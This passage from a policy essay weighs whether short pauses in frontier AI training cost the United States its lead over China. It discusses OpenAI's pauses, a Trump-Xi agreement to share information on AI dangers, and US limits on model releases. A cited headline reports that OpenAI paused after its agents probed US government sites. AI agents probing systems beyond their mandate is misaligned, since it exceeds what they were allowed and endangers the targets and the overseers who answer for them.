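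One reply is that a lead can absorb short pauses. Twenty-five days is about 14% of a six-month lead, though it is 41% of a two-month lead. A country that stopped for two weeks every quarter, while an equally fast rival never stopped, would use up a six-month lead in a little over three years. This reply works well for a pause to repair a sandbox, but less well for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless the rival slows down too.

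OpenAI's pauses probably shortened the United States' lead by much less than 25 days, because other American labs kept training. But if a joint project carried out all of the coalition's frontier training, every pause would stop all of that training, and the argument against pausing because of Chinese competition would apply in full.

The argument also explains less of the labs' behaviour than it seems to, because their closest competitors are mostly American. A rule binding every American lab could therefore relieve much of the competitive pressure without China's agreement.

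Another reply is that China may accept limits if the United States does. China also has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, and Amodei's third step depends on this. Two weeks before President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to explore such limits in their talks.

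### What governments have done

Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The reported agreement includes no limit on training. Sharing warnings could still help, since a government that learned of a serious accident in the other country might check its own labs for the same fault. But the agreement is weak evidence about whether China would accept a reciprocal slowdown.

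Trump soon made clear that he was not offering a pause. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" and intended to keep it that way. But a short pause does the least damage to a country's competitive position when its lead is large. The usual argument about China rules out pausing when the race is close, and Trump's reasoning would also rule it out when the United States is far ahead.

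OpenAI announced its second pause in the same week. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. The president's opposition to slowing down therefore did not prevent a company from pausing briefly, and no government is known to have pressed a developer to end a pause early.

No government is publicly known to have ordered a frontier training run to stop, either. The US government has instead restricted access and release. Besides the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because its abilities seemed similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reports. The government was therefore willing to cost leading American companies sales during a race when it saw a threat to national security.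 But those companies could keep training their next models, so the restrictions did not require the United States to give up any of its lead.
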